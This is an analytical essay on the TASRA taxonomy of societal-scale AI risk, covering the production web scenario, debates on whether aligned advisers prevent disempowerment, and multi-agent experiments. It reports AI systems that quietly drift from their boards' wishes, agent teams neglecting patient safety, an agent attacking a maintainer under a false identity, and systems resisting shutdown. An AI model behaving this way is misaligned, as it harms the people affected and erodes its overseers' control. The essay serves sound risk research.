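| Uncoordinated development | One group's system gains a crucial ability from another group's open-source algorithm | 1 |
| Unrecognized prepotence | A system becomes unstoppable after its release, to its developers' surprise | 2 |
| Unrecognized misalignment | Developers build a powerful system to do good and overestimate how safe it is | 3 |
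| Involuntary deployment | Hackers steal and run a system that its developers were still studying | None |
| Voluntary deployment | Developers release a deadly system out of indifference or malice | 4, 5 or 6 |

Involuntary deployment has no counterpart in TASRA because none of its questions concerns whether the creators agreed to a release. TASRA gives a "lab leak" as an example of Type 2, which fits if the creators expected the technology to stay in the laboratory and have little effect. If they knew it might escape and do great damage, the harm would count as willful indifference under TASRA's questions, even if they had guarded the technology well.

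TASRA divides voluntary deployment by motive. It makes indifference one type and splits malice between criminals and states, while ARCHES mentions indifference and malice only as examples. TASRA leaves out a third example from ARCHES, in which well-meaning developers release a deadly system because morally confusing arguments, perhaps written by an AI, have persuaded them to.

The larger change is that TASRA has a wider scope. ARCHES is about extinction, and it excludes extinction risk from weapons that AI might help people invent. TASRA covers any harm to a whole society, as well as harm to individuals if it is widespread enough, so an AI doesn't have to be prepotent to be included. The email program, for example, belongs in the classification even though people could switch it off at any time.

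TASRA also revises Russell's earlier approach. In 2019, Russell offered the relationship between one human and one machine as a model for the relationship between humanity and all its machines. Critch and Russell quote this and call it "not enough", because safety requires analyzing risks at many scales of organization at once.

ARCHES has a second level that TASRA lacks. It describes four social conditions that make a deadly deployment more likely, and says that there may be others:

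- *Unsafe development races*, in which rival teams neglect safety to get ahead.
- *Economic displacement*, in which AI systems take over so much of the economy that most people lose their bargaining power.
- *Human enfeeblement*, in which people who rely on machines become physically or mentally weaker, and less able to manage dangerous technology. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking measures such as attention span and literacy to detect a decline.
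- *Impaired discussion of extinction risk*, which could result from false alarms, party politics, secrecy or an association with science fiction. ARCHES offers no technical research to prevent this, but suggests that social science might help.

Listing these conditions is useful because a single condition can lead to several kinds of disaster. For example, a race may cause one team to overlook a danger and another to knowingly ignore it. TASRA would classify the first team's harm as Type 3 and the second's as Type 4, because only the second team expected harm, but reducing the pressure to race might have prevented both.

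### Two hard cases and a missing category

Critch and Russell do not discuss a laboratory that publicly expects a substantial risk of catastrophe and builds the technology anyway. Such a case is plausible, since TASRA opens with a 2023 statement, signed by AI executives among others, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Suppose such a laboratory takes every precaution it can think of, believes less careful rivals would otherwise build the technology first, and causes a catastrophe. TASRA's questions lead to "willful indifference", because the laboratory is a unified group that expected a major impact and a substantial risk but intended no harm. None of the questions concerns precautions, so this laboratory gets the same label as X-corp.

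The ARCHES tree classifies the disaster more mildly, as a mistake, if the laboratory thought its system would probably be safe, because the laboratory then failed to recognize the misalignment. TASRA's question about expected *risk* is better for identifying people who gamble knowingly, but the same label and remedy do not suit all of them. An audit can expose a company that hides the harm it does, but a laboratory that openly admits the risk and feels forced to race needs an agreement with its rivals. An extra question about whether the creators took serious precautions would separate these two cases and keep the tree exhaustive.

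A harmless tool that criminals repurpose is also hard to classify. Suppose a company makes software for delivery drones, expecting a modest business, and terrorists use it to deliver bombs. This is Type 2, because a unified group created the software and did not expect it to have a major impact. TASRA also lists the "unexpected repurposing of a research prototype" under Type 2. But Critch and Russell discuss repurposed drones under Type 5, which, according to the tree's questions, requires that the creators intend harm.

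Treating the terrorists as the creators of a new technology could resolve this, but TASRA does not specify how much someone must change a tool to become its creator. Every harm therefore fits somewhere in the tree, but it is not always clear where. The choice affects who should act. Under Type 2, the company should have foreseen the danger, while under Type 5, the terrorists are mainly to blame.

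TASRA has no separate category for an AI system that seeks power by itself, which is the danger in the usual argument. Its tree sorts harms by human accountability, so identical behavior by an AI could be Type 1, 2, 3 or 4, depending on who made the system and what they expected. Critch and Russell mention a system's incentive to prevent people from switching it off only in their discussion of Type 3. Sorting by accountability makes sense because a court can punish a company but not a program. But it separates cases that have the same technical cause and probably need the same technical remedy.

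*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes Yampolskiy's taxonomy as including AI that becomes dangerous independently, for example by repeatedly improving itself. Critch and Russell leave this category out of their summary of Yampolskiy's work. TASRA thus improves on the older taxonomy for AI with many creators, but is less informative when the AI itself is the source of the danger.

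### How other researchers received the taxonomy

In a June 2023 Alignment Forum post presenting TASRA, which drew almost no discussion, Critch called the decision tree the paper's most important figure. He thought many of the ideas would be familiar to the forum's readers, but hoped the paper would persuade a wider audience that logically exhaustive arguments are a good way to identify risks.

Later criticism has mostly concerned AI risk taxonomies in general. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists TASRA's six types in its literature survey and calls the coverage and categorization of risks in that literature "fairly subjective". TASRA's exhaustive tree is a reasonable answer to the complaint about coverage, but not to the one about categorization, because there is no logical reason to sort risks by accountability rather than by technical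 cause.

Slattery and colleagues raise a more practical objection. They class TASRA as a "high-level" framework, which describes how or why a risk arises instead of naming specific harms. They found that broad categories like "diffusion of responsibility" do not correspond to narrower ones such as misuse or noisy training data, and are too loosely specified to give people a shared understanding on their own.

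Slattery, Saeri and colleagues encountered this problem while building a database of AI risks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). TASRA is the first document on their list and one of four key papers they used to check whether their literature search was finding relevant documents. The 2024 version of the database contained 777 risks from 43 documents. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) expanded it to 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies.

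The repository classifies each risk by what causes it (a human, an AI system or something else), whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each of the three has an "other" option for unclear cases, so the scheme covers every risk without a decision tree. Slattery and colleagues coded TASRA as containing risks from both humans and AI, both intentional and unintentional. They coded some of these risks as arising after deployment and the timing of others as unclear.

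The repository's categories are adapted from Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which was chosen because it was simple, comprehensive, clearly defined and widely cited. Unlike TASRA's, they allow an AI system to be listed as the cause of a risk. The 2024 version lists AI systems as the cause of 51% of the risks and humans as the cause of 34%. The repository also uses "intentional" more broadly than TASRA, for any expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This seems to include harm that a company foresees and accepts for profit, which TASRA separates from harm that a criminal wants to cause.

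A second classification in the repository sorts risks by subject. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the repository's website, lists 24 subjects, including AI that pursues its own goals and "multi-agent risks", which was not among the 23 listed in 2024. Multi-agent risks come from interactions among AI systems, so they resemble TASRA's Type 1, but the categories differ. If one company owned all the interacting systems and expected them to be safe, the harm would fall under multi-agent risks in the repository but under Type 3 in TASRA.

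## Can AI cause a catastrophe for which no one is responsible?

Critch and Russell's real-world example of Type 1, in which no unified group is primarily accountable for the technology, is the "flash crash" of 2010. Stock-trading programs from many companies reacted to one another and, within minutes, cut the value of the US stock market by more than $1 trillion. Nobody had chosen how the programs would behave together, since each company had chosen only its own. People stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage. This was easier than restoring ruined farmland would be, because the damage was mostly to prices. The companies whose shares had fallen still had their buildings, staff and customers, so the shares could regain their value.

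A crash that takes minutes is at least easy to notice. In a slower, fictional example, scientists release a free program that answers questions about people from public information. Employers ask it whether applicants are likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the program too. It directs them towards the unemployed, and the arrests they make confirm its predictions. Courts struggle to ban it because the information is public.

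This story fits Type 1 less neatly than the crash does, because one group of scientists created the program. Critch and Russell's description of the type mentions accountability for a technology's "creation or use", but the question in their decision tree covers only creation. A literal answer to that question would put the story in one of the later types.

### The production web

The people who suffer in that story are a minority. Critch and Russell claim that all of humanity could lose its power in a similar way, and they tell a second story to show how.

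In the "production web" scenario, competing software companies sell a "management assistant" that recommends business decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their job. One company develops a version that writes software, including improvements to the assistant itself. Fully automated companies negotiate faster and sell more cheaply, so those that insist on human workers fail. At first, life improves in almost every country. Goods are cheap, and many people who lose their jobs receive enough severance pay to retire. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing begin to supply one another until they need nothing from anyone else.

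Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it, and auditors find no records that a person could follow. By the time everyone is sure that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies go on to use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is useful to the people who use it.
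2. Competition rewards companies that automate their own work and prefer automated trading partners, since both make them faster. Control passes gradually from people to AI systems.
3. People fail to agree on when to slow this down, or by how much.
4. The automated companies form a closed loop. Neither producing nor selling gives them a reason to protect people, and eventually they do harm.

The first two steps describe ordinary business behavior. For the third, Critch and Russell point to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. They also mention ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up guarding the trees. For the fourth, they compare the production web to algal blooms, which live on sunlight and seawater and sometimes poison swimmers as a side effect. The blooms show that a self-sustaining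 process can do harm without having a purpose. But companies, unlike blooms, have owners, so the fourth step still needs a reason why the owners can't make their companies serve them.

The idea is older than TASRA. ARCHES listed economic displacement among the conditions that make disaster more likely, and Critch later said that passage was about a slippery slope towards extinction through automation. He first told the production web story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends towards the same result no matter who carries out each part. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. The people at the front may swap places with those at the back, and someone who wanders off will catch up, but the group still arrives. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group to go elsewhere than to persuade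 one member to leave it.

To show that the production web is such a process, Critch retold the story with different details. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In the original, banks are too slow for the automated companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies. In a third version, the banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. A faster version takes about two years and ends with factories that build more factories. Competition to produce drives every version, so aligning or closing one company would not be enough to prevent the outcome. Critch's post recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making individual systems care about human survival.

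In every version of the story, the companies' real objectives are still "large and opaque networks of parameters" that nobody fully understands. Critch shows that the ending doesn't depend on which jobs disappear first, but he doesn't show that it would be the same if the AI systems were aligned.

### Would aligned advisers prevent it?

If every owner, voter and government had a capable AI adviser that honestly tried to help, some adviser would presumably warn them that the oxygen was running out. In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano asked why an aligned automated chief executive would not explain the situation to its board. He also asked why companies able to secure electricity for new factories would not work just as hard to secure food and air for their shareholders. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story know they could do much better for their owners and don't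 care. In his view, they are misaligned in the ordinary sense, and the story is dangerous only to the extent that they are misaligned.

Critch answered that the board would already have given up such conversations. At first the automated executive checks in regularly, and the board's feedback keeps it aligned. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them, perhaps against the executive's advice. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never agree to. Critch also treated alignment as a matter of degree. He compared perfect alignment to 1, which stays 1 when multiplied by itself a million times, and slightly imperfect alignment to 0.9999, which falls practically to zero. The comparison holds only if small failures compound and nobody corrects them.

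Christiano was not persuaded. He considered a system "a paradigm example of being misaligned" if it keeps its board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants. He thought alignment research was meant to prevent exactly this.

They also disagreed about how much a company loses by caring for people. Christiano gave an example in which the average investor saves 99% of income and a more humane one saves 95%. He estimated that the humane investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is instead proportional to the fraction of income saved, the humane investor's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900, and the share falls by less than a third. Either loss is small relative to the economy's growth.

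Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost little in the long run. He worried about an earlier period in which ruthless groups get ahead by being faster and others copy them, with each step too small to alarm a government. He suggested that groups with simple aims, such as production, might also cooperate better with each other than whole societies can. Christiano asked why American and Chinese manufacturers of the same product would share their methods, since a company that gave its methods away would lose to one that sold them. Critch replied that two automated monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it. But humane companies could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why the ruthless ones would win.

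Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, put more weight on governments, arguing that a handful of them could force companies to slow down. If their AI advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about a coming extermination, leaders would learn that they would die along with everyone else. Shulman thought they would then respond as they had to the threat of nuclear war, not as they had to climate change. Critch still gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction this century from a race between two or more cultures, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but he expected good alignment to remove most of the danger.

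Loyal AI advisers can also give bad advice. Critch's post describes a "flash war", in which two countries promise all-out retaliation against any attack and a faulty detection system triggers the retaliation. In one commenter's version, aligned AI advisers sincerely recommend the threats, leaders trust them because they have done well at other tasks, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems that were so bad at forecasting. The case still shows a gap in the argument from advisers, because an aligned system tries to help but may not know how.

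In April 2021, Christiano posted his own story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in which alignment is harder than he expects and society handles AI more competently, but the outcome is still worse than he expects. He described every machine in it as misaligned. Rohin Shah compared the two stories and judged that both relied on a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination, and that removing either failure would leave them no longer very plausible. Critch agreed with him.

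That is a substantial concession. Critch's production web story does need misaligned systems, and the TASRA version makes this clearer. The companies were loosely "maximizing production" in the 2021 version, but in the 2023 version they pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that they learned by imitating human business leaders. This explains where a bad objective might come from, but an AI system that imitates executives instead of serving its owners is still misaligned. As Christiano pointed out, the story is also hard to reconcile with Critch's view that companies will solve single/single alignment for commercial reasons.

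Coordination could still fail even if AI systems are aligned. An adviser can tell a board that a race is ruinous without giving it any way to stop its rivals. Shulman's answer depends on a small number of powerful governments that fear the same thing. It is convincing for a visible threat of extinction, but less convincing for a slow loss of influence in which some people benefit from each step and willingly accept it.

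Krueger wrote about the slower danger with Jan Kulveit and others in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and participants. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve human interests, and losing influence in one area makes it harder to resist losses in the others. This extends the production web by explaining why governments might fail too, since a state that gets its revenue from automated companies needs its voters less.

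One objection is that people with wise, aligned AI could ask it whether they were losing power and what to do. However, even a perfectly honest adviser's usefulness depends on who controls it. A commenter defending the paper's outlook questioned who the "we" consulting the AI would be, and imagined an adviser that confirms the danger and recommends a massive reform of government, but refuses to help bring it about because that would be illegal and the government helps to supervise the adviser.

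### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Researchers can test whether AI systems that behave well alone also behave well in groups, though they can't run an automated economy as an experiment. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, each with one project manager and eight programmers. All the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. In the task, patients die if the program misses their sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient.

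The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the cost goal. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95% of the sepsis cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each, an average of at least $1,445 per patient. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. How a model behaved alone, or in one kind of team, was a poor guide to how it would behave in another kind of team.

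Srinivasan and colleagues then looked for diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to fix it if they discovered the harm. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams in the sepsis task. Adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted repairs reduced the gap to 4 points, so these behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of it. The link was much weaker in the news task, where it held consistently for only one model. The data on these behaviors may also be biased, because an AI model labeled them after being given the outcome of each run, although it had to support every label with a quotation from the record.

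The best results came from making one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with the power to change anyone's code, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help.

All the agents in those teams worked towards one client's goals, but the production web has many owners. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a closer case in *Worse Together*. They built 77 scenarios in which several users share a scarce resource, and compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team of agents, one per user, that could message each other. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5.

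| Shared resource | Measure | One agent per user | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for releasing software | Value of released work, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honored a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did. Larger teams were also more passive. When groups sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

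The clinic results are relevant to the argument about advisers. In scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams often failed to book urgent patients in time, even though at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of those failures. A simple fix was to instruct the agents to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from any caller, which raised the overall success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's.

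Both experiments concern responsibility among AI agents in simulated tasks, whereas TASRA's claim is about companies, regulators and governments. The experiments make it more plausible that good behavior by each system won't produce a good overall result, but they provide little evidence about whether human institutions would let that result become catastrophic. The remedies are also easier to apply in a laboratory. Paliskara and colleagues found that a team leader improved the use of the computing budget, but the world economy has no such leader, and they warn that systems that arise on their own may lack one.

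### Who could answer for the harm?

"No one is responsible" can mean that no one person or group caused a harm, or that whoever caused it can't be held to account. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) studies the second problem. It defines accountability as a relationship in which someone must explain their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. It argues that in some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems, nobody can be held accountable in this sense. An AI agent can't be, because a court can't imprison it or make it feel remorse.

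Researchers drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to identify 20 conditions that make it impossible to hold anyone accountable, including opacity, responsibility spread over many contributors, and oversight that can't keep pace. They turned these into a questionnaire, applied it to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent attacked a volunteer who maintained a software project after the project rejected the agent's proposed code. The agent had a made-up human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it.

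That person may well have been responsible, unlike in the flash crash, where investigators could have known every company involved and still found no one in charge of the whole. The phrase "however hard anyone tries" also overstates the argument. Nguyen and colleagues mean that effort is useless while an arrangement persists, and they accept that changing the arrangement can make accountability possible. Requiring every agent to have a registered operator would be one such change. They add that some organizations benefit from being unaccountable and do not want to change.

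Critch and Russell propose three changes for Type 1. The first is regulation modeled on food and drug regulation, which is also their remedy for Type 4. Diners can't detect a little lead in one meal, but it accumulates, so regulators test food for them. Companies might likewise have to document how their algorithms interact with people and report their use of computing power. TASRA cites a proposal to require reports on computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips. Like the thresholds in ARCHES, this requirement would miss small systems that are harmful only in combination.

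The second change, meant to deal with that, is to have one or more institutions watch the "algorithmic economy" as a whole and assess whether humanity could still shut it down or redirect it. They would look in particular for production webs that were becoming self-contained. The third change is a new technical discipline, drawing on control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory, from which these institutions could learn what to look for. A first step might be to diagram how automated industries supply one another.

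Of the three, oversight addresses the argument's third step most directly, since people can't agree to stop a process that nobody has noticed. But an institution that only watches has the same limitation as an honest adviser. It also needs the authority to act on what it finds, and that authority has to apply across borders. Otherwise companies can move to countries with looser rules, as they do in Critch's 2021 story. Critch and Russell similarly argue that unless other places adopt privacy laws like those in Europe and California, the laws may affect only where harmful algorithms operate.
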